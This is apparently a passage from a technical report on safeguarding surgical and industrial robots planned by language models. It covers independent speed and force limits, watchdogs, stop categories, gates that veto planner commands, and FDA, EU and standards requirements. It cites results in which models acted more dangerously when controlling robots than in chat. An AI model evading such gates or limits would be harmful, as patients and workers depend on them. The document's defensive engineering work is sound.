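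Leveson and Turner explain that without a log of the machine's internal state, investigators cannot tell whether a sensor gave a wrong reading, the software gave a wrong command or the actuator failed to follow a correct one. For a robot with a language model, the log should also contain the request, the images, the model's version, its plan and each gate's decision. If a tool touched an artery, investigators could compare the distance the software calculated with the distance on a later scan.

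### Limits the planner cannot change

An independent safety function measures the robot's speed, position or force and stops the robot if the reading exceeds a fixed limit. It runs on separate safety hardware, and the language model has no command to change the limit. Universal Robots, a maker of industrial arms, provides two sets of limits, Normal and Reduced, and a dedicated safety input switches between them. A factory could connect that input to a scanner that detects people. Connecting it to the language model would be a mistake, because the model could wrongly conclude that the room was empty and restore full speed.

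In the artery example, suppose the safety function takes 50 milliseconds to detect a problem and the brakes take another 100 milliseconds to stop the tool. At 10 mm/s, the tool can travel at most 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 mm. This figure is cautious because it assumes the tool moves at full speed until it stops. With steady braking, the tool would travel 1 mm, half of it before the brakes act and half while they do. To protect the 2 mm margin using the cautious figure, the function has to trigger when the tool is 3.5 mm from the artery. A speed limit of 3 mm/s would cut the worst-case travel to 0.45 mm.

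Force limits need similar allowances. With the earlier tissue stiffness of 0.5 newtons per millimetre, a limit of 1 newton triggers once the tool has pressed in 2 mm. The tool could then travel another 1.5 mm, raising the force to 1.75 newtons. To keep the force below 1 newton at this speed, the function would have to trigger at 0.25 newtons. That may be too sensitive for useful work, so slowing the tool near tissue is a better solution.

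Like the collision checks on laboratory arms, these limits do not check a movement's purpose. They are independent of the system they protect only if they share no critical part with it. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective on the accidents, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### When the planner is late, disconnected or contradictory

A watchdog timer detects a program that has stopped running. The program must reset the timer at regular intervals, and if it doesn't, the timer runs out and triggers a stop. Suppose the controller resets the timer every millisecond and the timer runs out after 20 milliseconds. If the controller freezes while the tool is moving at 10 mm/s, the tool travels 0.2 mm before the stop begins.

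The watchdog waits 20 milliseconds before triggering a stop because a single missed reset may be harmless. A two-hour operation has 7.2 million resets. If one in 10 million is late for some harmless reason, stopping after every missed reset would needlessly interrupt about half of all operations. Waiting avoids most of these stops. However, a program that resets its timer on time can still give wrong commands, so a watchdog cannot replace the other limits.

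A language model may take several seconds to reply, so the robot has to remain safe while it waits. A late command can also be wrong because the scene has changed. If the model bases a command on a four-second-old image and the artery is drifting at 1 mm/s, the artery is now 4 mm from its position in the image. One solution is to attach the image's time to each command and reject commands that are too old. If the system can tolerate an error of 0.5 mm, the limit at this drift would be half a second, which few language models could meet. It would therefore be better for the gate to recheck the command against a fresh map just before the robot moves.

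If the connection to a remote model fails, software on the robot must be able to bring the robot to a safe state by itself. *When seconds matter*, a 2026 review, describes a similar problem in robotic surgery, where losing communication between the surgeon's console and the robot may force the team to change technique or end the operation. It recommends agreeing on a procedure in advance and practising it. When the connection returns, the robot should discard the old plan and wait for a person to confirm a new one. A machine that resumes without confirmation can injure someone who has approached it in the meantime, as the forklift did.

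A planner might contradict itself by ordering the left gripper to hold a vessel and, in the next command, to release it before the vessel has been secured. A gate that tracks what each gripper is holding can refuse the release, keep the grip unchanged and ask the surgeon.

Redundancy helps when sensors contradict each other. With two position sensors, the safety controller can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which sensor is wrong, so it has to stop the robot. A third sensor allows a majority decision. Suppose two sensors each miss a fault once in 1,000 times. If their failures were independent, both would miss it once in a million times. But if a tenth of each sensor's failures came from a shared cause, such as the same power supply, both would miss it about once in 10,000 times. Sending the same image to the same language model twice adds even less protection, because both answers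 can contain the same mistake.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, a standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The table combines the definitions in Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* with the uses the company gives for its own arms.

| Category | What happens | Power to the motors afterwards | Use on these arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power is removed immediately | Off | A safety limit exceeded, or a fault |
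| 1 | The arm stops under control, then loses power | Off | Emergency stop |
| 2 | The arm stops under control and holds its position | On | Protective stop |

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts, so it can work even if the controller has failed. But each joint brakes as fast as it can, and Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns that the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path. Removing power does not always stop a machine at once. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, part of a manual for motor drives, tells users to keep people away while the machine coasts to a standstill.

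An emergency stop button should act directly on the safety circuit, bypassing the language model, but somebody still has to press it in time.

### How far a factory arm must stay from people

Engineers can let a person walk up to a robot arm without a fence if the arm always stops before the person can reach it. Sensors measure the distance between person and arm, and the safety controller stops the arm when that distance falls below a calculated minimum, called the protective separation distance.

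| Part of the distance | Assumption | Length (m) |
|---|---|---|
| The person's approach | Walks at 1.6 m/s for the 0.5 seconds until the arm is still | 0.8 |
| The robot's travel before it brakes | Moves at 1 m/s during a reaction time of 0.1 seconds | 0.1 |
| The robot's stopping distance | Brakes steadily from 1 m/s for 0.4 seconds | 0.2 |
| Allowances | Errors in measured positions and the reach of a hand the sensor has not detected | 0.1 |

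The minimum distance is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.2 m. Two thirds of that is the distance the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes.

The minimum distance therefore increases sharply with reaction time. If a gate that takes 1.5 seconds had to decide whether the person was in danger, the person and the robot would approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s during that time. The minimum would grow by 3.9 m, to 5.1 m, which is more space than many factory cells have. Slowing the robot reduces the minimum. At 0.25 m/s, with a braking time of 0.1 seconds, it is about 0.46 m.

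The planner can affect this minimum distance without changing any safety setting. If it chooses a heavier load and the arm needs 0.6 seconds to brake, the minimum rises from 1.2 m to about 1.6 m. Engineers should either calculate the distance for the heaviest load the planner may choose or have the safety controller measure the load.

The allowance for a hand is easy to underestimate. A scanner at ankle height may place a worker 1.2 m away while an outstretched hand is much closer, so the 0.1 m allowance in the example would be far too small for such a scanner. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, a study of severe injuries reported to OSHA, calls for guards and collision-avoidance systems that detect individual limbs.

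### When stopping can injure the patient

A factory arm is usually safe once it stops, as long as it isn't trapping anyone. Stopping may not make a surgical robot safe, because it may be holding a vessel shut or have a needle halfway through tissue, and the patient's breathing can still move that tissue.

| Response | When it helps | How it can injure |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the position | The tool is clear of tissue | Moving tissue pulls against a fixed tool |
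| Hold the force | A clamp is closing a vessel | The clamp cuts off blood flow for too long |
| Retract | The tool is free and its way out is clear | The tool tears tissue or releases a vessel |
| Hand over | The surgeon is ready and can see the tool | Nobody is in control during the change |

Suppose a needle is in tissue that moves 5 mm with each breath and has a stiffness of 0.5 newtons per millimetre. A robot that freezes rigidly could pull on the tissue with up to 2.5 newtons. Retracting may be worse, because a curved needle has to leave along its own arc and would tear the tissue if pulled straight out. The robot would do better to keep hold of the needle and let its arm move with the tissue. A category 0 stop would prevent this because the arm needs power to do it.

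A robot clamping a bleeding vessel should keep its gripping force constant and let the arm follow the tissue. If the motors provide the grip, cutting the power could loosen it. A spring or mechanical latch would keep the jaws closed even in a power failure, but the surgeon would then need a manual way to release them.

Keeping a clamp closed during a malfunction is safe only for a limited time, because the tissue beyond it may have no blood supply. *Comparative outcomes of Hugo RAS and Versius surgical systems versus da Vinci* describes a study by Antonelli and colleagues that recorded 20 malfunctions with the Hugo surgical robot, half of which took more than five minutes to resolve. No patient harm was reported from these malfunctions. Still, the robot should display how long a clamp has been closed, and the team should have a manual instrument ready.

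A surgeon needs time to take control, so the robot can only hand over from a state that is stable without the surgeon. It therefore has to hold the clamp or the needle before it transfers control.

The language model should not choose among these responses because it may be the component that has just failed, even though it may also have the most information about the purpose of the current step. Surgeons and engineers can decide in advance which response suits each situation, and the safety controller can then select it without the model. Once the situation is stable, the surgeon should decide what happens next.

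The safety controller still has to identify the situation. It should rely on direct measurements, such as whether the jaws are closed and how hard they are gripping, because the phase network was so unreliable in the rabbit operations. These measurements cannot distinguish a vessel from a piece of gauze, so closed jaws should stay closed until the surgeon decides otherwise. Releasing a vessel could cause serious bleeding, while holding gauze for a few extra minutes does little harm.

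## What medical-device regulators ask for

A manufacturer that builds such protections into a surgical robot must still show a regulator that they work. In the United States, that regulator is the FDA, whose documents on robots and AI differ greatly in legal force. Manufacturers must obey statutes and regulations. Final guidance explains how the FDA thinks they can comply, but they may choose another way. Draft guidance is open to comment and not yet in use, and the FDA publishes discussion papers only to collect opinions.

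| Document | Status in December 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and the FDA's regulations | Binding | Routes to market, quality management, injury reports |
| Guidance on predetermined change control plans | Final, not binding | Changes to AI software that the FDA accepts in advance |
| Guidance on AI-enabled device software (January 2025) | Draft | Contents of an application, upkeep of the software |
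| Guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices (September 2026) | Draft | Tests and clinical data for surgical robots |
| Paper on generative AI (August 2026) | Discussion paper | Possible ways to judge risk and competence |

Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA wants to finalise both drafts and write a first draft on generative AI in the 12 months from October 2026.

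### Three routes to the US market

US law sorts devices by risk into Classes I, II and III. Most surgical robots are in Class II and reach the market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer names a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale, and shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

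The da Vinci robot's maker brought it to market by showing that it was equivalent to laparoscopic devices, the instruments for keyhole surgery, according to FDAnews' *FDA Workshop Examines RASD Challenges, Opportunities*. The FDA's letter on the *da Vinci SP Surgical System (SP1098); da Vinci E-200 Generator* (2026) still places the robot in Class II, under the regulation for endoscopes and their accessories.

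The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no suitable predicate. The FDA puts each device in Class I or II and can attach special controls, which are binding requirements for every later device of that type. The device can then serve as a predicate. Hominis, a robot for gynaecological operations, took this route in 2021.

Class III devices, which carry the highest risk, normally need premarket approval. The manufacturer has to show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness with evidence about the device itself, usually including a clinical trial, rather than by comparison with an existing device. Many later changes need a further application, which would be difficult for a manufacturer whose supplier replaced the language model every few months.

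The FDA authorises a robot for particular operations. Shapiro and Mullen (2021), in *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment*, criticised the agency for no longer clearing new surgical robots as general tools. Others think the agency clears new uses too easily. A petition published by Northeastern University School of Law (2026) asks the FDA to remove a type of mastectomy from the approved uses of the da Vinci SP, calling the robot unproven for that operation. A planner that accepts any spoken request could start an operation outside the robot's authorised uses, so the check on instructions needs a list of those uses.

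### Why open-ended output strains the comparison

Engineers can compare two conventional devices by giving both the same inputs and measuring the outputs. A language model can answer the same request in many ways, and engineers can't list every possible output of a planner that writes code, so they can't test them all. A language-model planner also raises the question of whether the machine has chosen the right action, which doesn't arise with a hand-controlled robot. That looks like a different question of safety, and if the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can't use a hand-controlled robot as the predicate for a 510(k) submission.

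SAGES, a society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, says in a white paper that today's device classes were designed for equipment with fixed functions, not for machines that combine hardware with AI.

Manufacturers can make the comparison easier by restricting the model. If it can only choose among six tested camera movements, engineers can compare each movement with the predicate's and test the model's choices separately. UpDoc divides the work similarly, leaving the insulin dose to fixed software. De Novo seems a better fit for a planner with more freedom. The FDA could then make an independent gate one of the special controls, and every later robot of that type would need one.

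Device law may still cover a planner that only displays advice. US law excludes some software that supports a clinician's decisions, but not software that analyses medical images, so a program that recommends movements based on the endoscope image would still be a device.

### The draft guidance on surgical robots

The FDA released its draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices in late September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reports that the 50-page draft covers system stability and latency, control of the instruments' motion and position, visualisation, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training.

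According to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), the FDA's draft applies to robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots and those that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, although the FDA says some of its recommendations may be relevant to them. It is unclear whether the draft covers a robot that follows a language model's plan. Such a robot is arguably under supervision if a surgeon approves every step, but it might count as autonomous if the surgeon only watches.

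A language-model planner also changes what the usual tests must measure. In a robot that a surgeon controls by hand, latency is the delay between the movement of the hand and that of the instrument. At 10 mm/s, a 0.2-second delay lets the tool travel 2 mm further than the surgeon intended, which is the whole protected margin in the artery example. With a planner, the manufacturer should also measure the age of the image each command is based on.

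Tests of motion control carry over more easily than clinical data, because the controller has to follow a path accurately whether a surgeon or a planner chose it. If surgeons chose every movement in a clinical trial, the results provide little evidence about the movements a planner would choose.

The FDA's 2016 final guidance on human factors, the study of how people use a device and the mistakes they make, recommends testing at least 15 people from each group of users. If 15 surgeons review a faulty plan and all reject it, up to 18% of similar surgeons could still accept it, according to the exact formula used earlier for trials with no failures. A test of this size can reveal a confusing display, but it can't show that surgeons will reliably stop a dangerous plan.

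Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices, align the draft with its other guidance, and address questions about animal tests and simulation, according to *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In a letter of 23 November listed by Targeted News Service, AdvaMed, a trade association of device makers, urged the FDA to make the draft more risk-based and less prescriptive.

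AdvaMed has a point about planners, because a fixed latency limit for hand-controlled robots could be meaningless for a planner. But flexible guidance also lets each manufacturer choose its own tests, which makes robots harder to compare. Guidance on simulation may matter most, because nobody can run 30,000 animal trials to show that dangerous commands are rarer than 1 in 10,000. Manufacturers therefore need to know what simulator evidence the FDA will accept.

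### The December workshop

On 2 and 3 December 2026, the FDA held a public workshop on the robots outside the draft's scope. The FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and the public to describe their experience with such devices. According to Medmarc, the programme included terminology, technical considerations, benefits and risks, and future policy for devices still in development.

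RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems and that developments in several fields have accelerated their autonomous capabilities. The workshop created no requirements, and terminology was still on its programme, which suggests that FDA guidance on autonomous surgical robots is some way off.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

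The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's paper contains 26 questions and proposes no policy change. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, says the FDA left open whether it could adopt these ideas under its present powers or would need new ones from Congress.

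The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on two axes, one for how independently the function acts and one for how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The first axis runs from providing information without directing anyone to acting with full autonomy. The table applies this axis to the tool beside the artery.

| Activity | What the planner does | What can still prevent an injury |
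|---|---|---|
| Non-directive information | Labels the vessels on the screen | The surgeon, who decides what to do and moves the tool |
| Action-directing information | Recommends moving the tool towards the artery | The surgeon, who can reject the advice |
| Supervised action | Moves the tool under a surgeon's supervision | Automatic checks, and the surgeon's approval or veto |
| Full autonomy | Moves the tool without supervision | Automatic checks alone |

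Severity is high in every row because a torn artery can kill the patient. Camera control on the same robot would usually have a lower severity rating.

Supervised action is a very broad category that could include both a robot that waits for approval and one that keeps moving unless the surgeon vetoes the movement. The axes also leave out how likely a mistake is. A gate that stops 99% of dangerous movements makes the robot much safer without changing its independence or the damage a wrong movement would do.

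### Examining a planner like a doctor

The FDA also raises the idea of assessing these devices for competence, much as doctors are assessed through examinations, supervised practice and periodic reassessment. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes two stages, with benchmark tests outside the clinic followed by confirmation in clinical use. The manufacturer would test the finished device as people will use it, rather than the general-purpose foundation model underneath. The SayDo and RoboHarm results support this choice, because several models behaved far more dangerously when controlling a robot than in chat.

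Shadow deployment is one way to give a planner something like supervised practice. The planner receives live images and writes commands during a real operation, but it is not connected to the motors. Engineers then compare its commands with what the surgeon did. A thousand operations with 200 decisions each would produce 200,000 comparisons, and the planner's commands would not put any patient at risk.

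In these comparisons, the surgeon keeps the operation on course, so the planner never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. Good predictions of the surgeon's movements did not guarantee safe control in the rabbit simulator. Shadow deployment can expose a bad planner, but the manufacturer also has to test the planner while it is in control, starting in a simulator.

Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* lists monitoring after a device goes on sale among the paper's subjects. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that industry groups responded to an earlier FDA request about monitoring AI devices by asking the agency to rely on existing quality-management rules. The American Hospital Association instead wanted risk-based standards that manufacturers would have to follow after deployment.

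Whichever approach the FDA chooses, a robot's gate can supply useful data. Suppose the gate normally refuses 2 commands in 1,000 and an update doubles that rate. At 200 commands per operation, the hospital would see about 40 refusals in 50 operations instead of the expected 20, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting the same change from injuries that occur in 1 in 10,000 operations would take years.

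Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) discusses the FDA's questions about agents, which carry out several steps and use other software with less human review. A surgical planner that calls functions to find a vessel, choose a tool and move it is one such agent. Judging each function separately could miss a danger that arises only when they are combined. For example, changing a tool is harmless on its own, as is releasing a clamp on an empty gripper, but changing the tool that holds a vessel shut causes bleeding.

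### How safe is safe enough?

The paper does not explain how to turn a position on the axes into a pass mark. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), Covington objects that developers can't tell which tests, monitoring or regulatory expectations apply to a given function, or how the axes relate to Classes I, II and III. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them and use them to decide how much evidence a device needs.

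A manufacturer could start from the injuries it would accept. Suppose it decides that wrong commands may injure an artery in at most 1 operation in 10,000. Each operation has 200 commands, the gate misses 5% of the dangerous ones, and every dangerous command that gets through causes an injury. If p is the share of commands that are dangerous, the limit is

200 × p × 0.05 = 1/10,000

so p can be at most 1 in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this takes about 300,000 independent test commands without a dangerous one. A better gate reduces the burden, since one that missed only 0.5% would allow ten times as many dangerous commands and need a tenth of the tests. The manufacturer would also have to show that the gate performs this well on the planner's real mistakes.

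MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* reports more than 3.1 million da Vinci operations in 2025. At that volume, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow about 310 injured arteries a year. That rate might be a great improvement in an operation where surgeons injure the artery more often, or unacceptable in one where they almost never do. A pass mark for a planner therefore needs a comparison with surgeons doing the same operation, and the FDA hasn't yet said how close that comparison should be.

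### When the supplier updates the model

Few makers of surgical robots train their own language models. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the developer of a foundation model may change it without any decision by the device's manufacturer. If the model runs on the developer's servers, a planner could behave differently a day after passing every test.

Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise certain changes to a device together with the device itself, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects, the tests each change must pass, and how the changes affect benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. The FDA has issued final guidance on these plans for AI software. A separate draft guidance from January 2025 covers the wider upkeep of AI devices. Medmarc's *FDA Product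 Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance* reports that the public summary of an application would describe the type of model, its data and how the manufacturer intends to update it. Trade associations object that this draft suits complex AI better than simple systems, according to RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*.

For a robot, a sensible plan would begin by fixing the exact version of the model. When the supplier releases a new one, the manufacturer runs it on stored test scenes, then in a simulator and in shadow deployment. If it passes, the manufacturer installs it on a few robots and keeps the old version available as a fallback. A change that gives the robot a new use, such as a different operation, would normally need a new application.

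The tests have to include the gate. Suppose the old model writes 10 dangerous plans in 10,000 test scenes and the gate catches 9 of them. The new model writes only 8, but the gate catches just 4 because the mistakes are unfamiliar. The number of dangerous plans reaching the robot rises from 1 to 4, even though the model has improved. An update plan that required only a better score from the model would have allowed this change.

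A supplier can also withdraw the old version of a model before the new one passes testing. The contract should guarantee enough notice to test the new version, or the manufacturer can run an open-weight model on its own computers and control the updates itself. However, the open-weight models did much worse than the proprietary ones in the patient-room test.

The FDA is considering a voluntary master file to help manufacturers who know little about a supplier's model. The developer would send information about its model to the FDA in confidence, and the agency could consult it when reviewing a device. According to Applied Clinical Trials, the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show safety and effectiveness itself. This would protect trade secrets, but if the manufacturer can't read the file, it can't use it to design a better gate.

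### The standards behind an application

Technical standards describe how to produce much of this evidence. They are usually voluntary, but regulators accept them as a way to meet many legal requirements. ISO 13485, the international standard for managing the quality of medical devices, has been binding in the United States since 2 February 2026 as part of the FDA's quality rules. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) announced draft guidance on presenting this information in applications.

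ISO 14971, the risk-management standard, defines risk as the combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. It therefore includes probability, which the FDA's two axes omit. The manufacturer traces each hazard to a hazardous situation and then to harm, as in machine safety. For example, if the tool enters the margin around the artery in 1 in 1,000 operations and 1 in 20 such entries injures the artery, the probability of injury is 1 in 20,000 per operation. ISO 14971 also ranks ways to reduce risk, with safer design first, protective measures second, and warnings or training last. A tool that cannot reach the artery is therefore preferable to a gate, and a gate is preferable to warning the surgeon.

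IEC 62304 covers the development and maintenance of medical software. It grades software from Class A, which cannot contribute to an injury, to Class C, which could contribute to a death or serious injury. These classes are separate from the FDA's device classes. As amended in 2015, the standard requires manufacturers to assume that the software will fail when they classify it, and to count only protections outside the software system. A language model that directs a tool near an artery would be in Class C unless an independent protection, such as a mechanical stop, reduced the possible harm. An instruction in the model's prompt to avoid arteries would not lower the class, because the prompt is part of the software system.

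The standard also has a category for software of unknown provenance, which includes ready-made software whose development records the manufacturer lacks. A language model from an outside supplier fits that description. The manufacturer must specify what it needs from such software and examine any published list of known faults. This works reasonably well for a database program, but nobody can write a complete list of the requests a language model will misunderstand.

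IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements for robotically assisted surgical equipment to the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment. Both standards cover essential performance, meaning performance whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. On a robot that clamps vessels, keeping the clamp closed would probably count as essential performance, and the manufacturer would have to show that the clamp stays closed despite a fault in the planner.

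IEC TR 60601-4-1 is a technical report on autonomy, so it offers guidance rather than requirements. It divides work into generating, selecting, executing and monitoring options, which helps identify who does what. If the language model proposes one path and the surgeon can only accept it, the model has generated the option and largely selected it too, so the surgeon's approval involves less choice than the word suggests.

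### An assurance case for one movement

Standards specify what a manufacturer should examine, but a reviewer also needs to see why the results together show that the robot is safe. An assurance case is a structured argument for this, in which the manufacturer makes a claim about safety, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The FDA already recommends one in its final guidance on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs through a tube.

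Suppose the tool's measured distance from the artery is 5 mm, the software limits its speed to 3 mm/s, and the language model outputs a command to move it 1 mm closer. The main claim is that the tool stays at least 2 mm from the artery.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The marked vessel is the artery | The surgeon marked it before seeing the plan | The surgeon marked the wrong vessel |
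| The measured distance is wrong by at most 1.5 mm | Measurements on realistic tissue | The camera's alignment shifts during the operation |
| The tool never exceeds 3 mm/s | Proof of the speed filter and tests of an independent limit | The filter and the limit use the same faulty sensor |
| The tool stops within 0.35 mm | Braking tests with the heaviest tool | Worn brakes |
| The tool can safely stay where it stops | Surgeons' review of this step | The tool is holding tissue |

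If the stop command comes after 1 mm, the remaining distance in the worst case is 5 − 1 − 0.35 − 1.5 = 2.15 mm. This appears to support the claim with 0.15 mm to spare, provided the artery stays still. A reviewer might notice that every line assumes this. The movement takes about 0.46 seconds, including the time to react and brake, so an artery drifting towards the tool at 1 mm/s would come 0.46 mm closer. That would leave the tool about 1.7 mm away, inside the protected margin.

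The manufacturer could either add a supporting claim that the artery drifts by at most 0.3 mm/s, with measurements to prove it, or shorten the permitted movement. The greatest strength of the case is that no part of it requires the language model to be right, so the evidence for the speed limit and the brakes still holds after the model is updated. An assurance case can still mislead if its writers collect only evidence that supports the claim, so someone other than the designers should look for evidence against it.

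### Medical-device law and the AI Act in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied in every member state since May 2021. Every device must meet general safety and performance requirements, and all but the lowest-risk devices generally need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state appoints to assess devices. The regulation has no direct counterpart to the US 510(k) route, but manufacturers can use evidence from an equivalent device to support the clinical evaluation if they show that the two devices match technically, biologically and clinically.

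Software that drives a device belongs to the same class as the device, so a planner can't be in a lower class than the robot it controls. The regulation also requires software to perform repeatably and reliably, and to have suitable protection if a single fault occurs. A language model can give different plans for the same request. A manufacturer could reduce this variation through the model's settings, but showing that every plan the gate allows is safe would be more convincing.

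The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs an assessment by a notified body, as a surgical robot normally would. The manufacturer must manage risks, keep automatic logs, test accuracy and robustness, and design the system so that people can oversee it. These people must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The Act explicitly requires them to be aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

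The EU AI Act requires human oversight to suit a system's risks and autonomy, so a stop button alone would not be enough for a robot that clamps a vessel, or for a supervisor who has only half a second to react. A notified body could use this requirement to reject a design that depends on impossibly fast reactions. But the Act doesn't set a reaction time or an acceptable rate of missed errors, and studies of reviewers suggest that knowing about automation bias does little to protect against it.

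These high-risk duties do not apply to medical devices yet. They were originally due to apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, but amendments that EU legislators agreed in 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028. The Medical Device Regulation continues to apply in the meantime. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of its duties would apply to them only through medical-device law. This proposal is not binding, so a manufacturer planning a robot for 2028 has to prepare for the duties as they stand.

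Under the AI Act, a change that the manufacturer planned in advance and that formed part of the original assessment is not a substantial modification and needs no new assessment. This resembles the American change control plans, but the FDA's acceptance of a plan does not bind a notified body. A manufacturer that sells in both markets may therefore have to go through two approval processes for one update to its language model.

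In 2021, China's medical-products regulator issued guidance that puts AI software in the highest-risk class if its algorithm is not yet well established in medicine and it helps clinicians make decisions, for example by drawing up a treatment plan. A language model that plans surgical steps would probably meet both conditions. In Great Britain, binding rules in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor their devices systematically after sale. These rules cover medical devices generally, so a robot's maker would have to decide how to monitor the planner, and reviewing the gate's refusals would be a good first step.

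## What machinery law and industrial standards ask for

A surgical robot needs a regulator's clearance or a notified body's certificate before a hospital can buy it, but most industrial robots need neither. Instead, the company that builds the machine assesses and reduces the risks, usually by following international standards, and takes responsibility for the result.

The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has two parts. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the arm alone, treats it as an incomplete machine, and excludes medical, healthcare and service robots. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), covers the whole application and the cell around it, from design to disposal. An arm that is nearly harmless holding a sponge can be deadly holding a saw, so assessing the arm alone would not be enough.

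### From a risk assessment to a required reliability

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets out the steps of the risk assessment. The manufacturer defines the machine's intended use and foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards, and estimates how severe and how likely each injury would be. It then reduces the risks in the same order as under ISO 14971, with safer design first and warnings last. Spoken orders make foreseeable misuse much harder to define, because a worker can ask the robot for anything.

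Some protective measures depend on the control system, such as stopping the arm when someone enters the cell. These are called safety functions, and each must meet a required level of reliability. ISO 13849-1, a standard on safety-related control systems, bases that level on whether the injury could be serious, whether people are often exposed to the hazard, and whether they can usually avoid it. If an arm could crush someone, and workers enter the cell every few minutes but can usually step away in time, the required performance level is d on a scale from a to e.

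IEC 61508, a general standard on functional safety, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) instead. Both scales limit how often a function may fail dangerously, for example by leaving the arm running when it should have stopped.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average time between failures (years) | Corresponding integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 1 to 11 | None |
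| b | 3 to 10 | 11 to 38 | SIL 1 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 38 to 114 | SIL 1 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 114 to 1,140 | SIL 2 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,140 to 11,400 | SIL 3 |

IEC 61508 also has a SIL 4, which is ten times stricter than SIL 3, but machinery rarely needs it.

### Why testing can't get a language model to level d

Level d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 million hours without a failure under the 3/n rule, or about 342 years for one robot running day and night. A hundred robots would need about 3.4 years, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model by then.

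Engineers calculate the reliability of a relay circuit from data on its components instead of testing it for 342 years. Suppose two relays can each cut the power to the motors, each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average, and the safety controller tests both every hour and finds every fault. The probability that both fail independently in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. Shared causes, such as a voltage spike that disables both relays, matter far more. If they account for 2% of failures, the circuit fails about 0.2 times per million hours, which meets level d.

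This calculation doesn't work for a language model, because its mistakes are closer to what engineers call systematic failures. These are built into the design rather than caused by worn parts, and they recur whenever the same conditions do.

For conventional software, engineers control systematic failures by writing a specification, reviewing the code against it and testing the result. This is difficult with AI. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), lists among the problems the lack of a specification written in advance, limited test coverage and unpredictable behaviour. For example, engineers cannot specify in advance the correct response to every sentence a factory worker might say.

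Engineers therefore usually keep the language model outside the safety function and rely on independent limits on speed, distance and force. They assume that the model may issue the worst command the robot can physically carry out, and they design the safety functions to make even that command tolerable, so they do not need to know how often the model is wrong.

### The 2025 robot standards

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required level d for every safety-related control function, along with a structure in which no single fault disables the function. The 2025 edition largely drops this blanket rule, according to *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by Matthias Umbreit, who sits on the international committee for robot standards. An annex to Part 2 now gives a separate default level for almost every conceivable safety function.

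| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous functions | c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Stops the hazardous functions that a protective device guards against | d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop, typically when a person in the cell releases a hand-held switch | d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below a set speed of at most 250 mm/s | d or SIL 2 |

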